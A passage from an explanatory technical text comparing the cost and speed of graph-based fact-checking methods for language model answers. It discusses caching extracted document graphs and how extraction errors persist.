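With a small checker, the number of calls hardly affects the running time. In the GraphCheck paper's timings, MiniCheck made five calls per claim in 0.01 seconds, while ACUEval took 5.9 seconds for five calls to Llama 3.3 70B. The adapted version of GraphRAG was the most expensive method at $47.90, more than six times the cost of having Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the text.

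Storing a document's graph lets many answers reuse a single extraction. Under the assumptions above, this saves 4,000 tokens of reading and 2,000 of writing each time the same passages are retrieved again. That suits a small collection that users consult constantly, such as a company's leases or a set of medical guidelines. For a collection as large as Wikipedia, most of the extraction would be done on passages that nobody ever retrieves. A developer could instead extract each passage's graph the first time a search returns it, so that only the first user waits for the extraction.

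The program still has to merge duplicate names for every question, because each search can return a new combination of passages. Mistakes in the stored graph also remain until someone rebuilds it. If the extractor dropped "lorries" from the sentence about the Kestrel Bridge, every later check will accept a claim of full closure. And if the developer has the model check rejected facts against the text to avoid false alarms, the model has to read the 4,000 tokens of passages, which takes about as much computation as one-pass reading.
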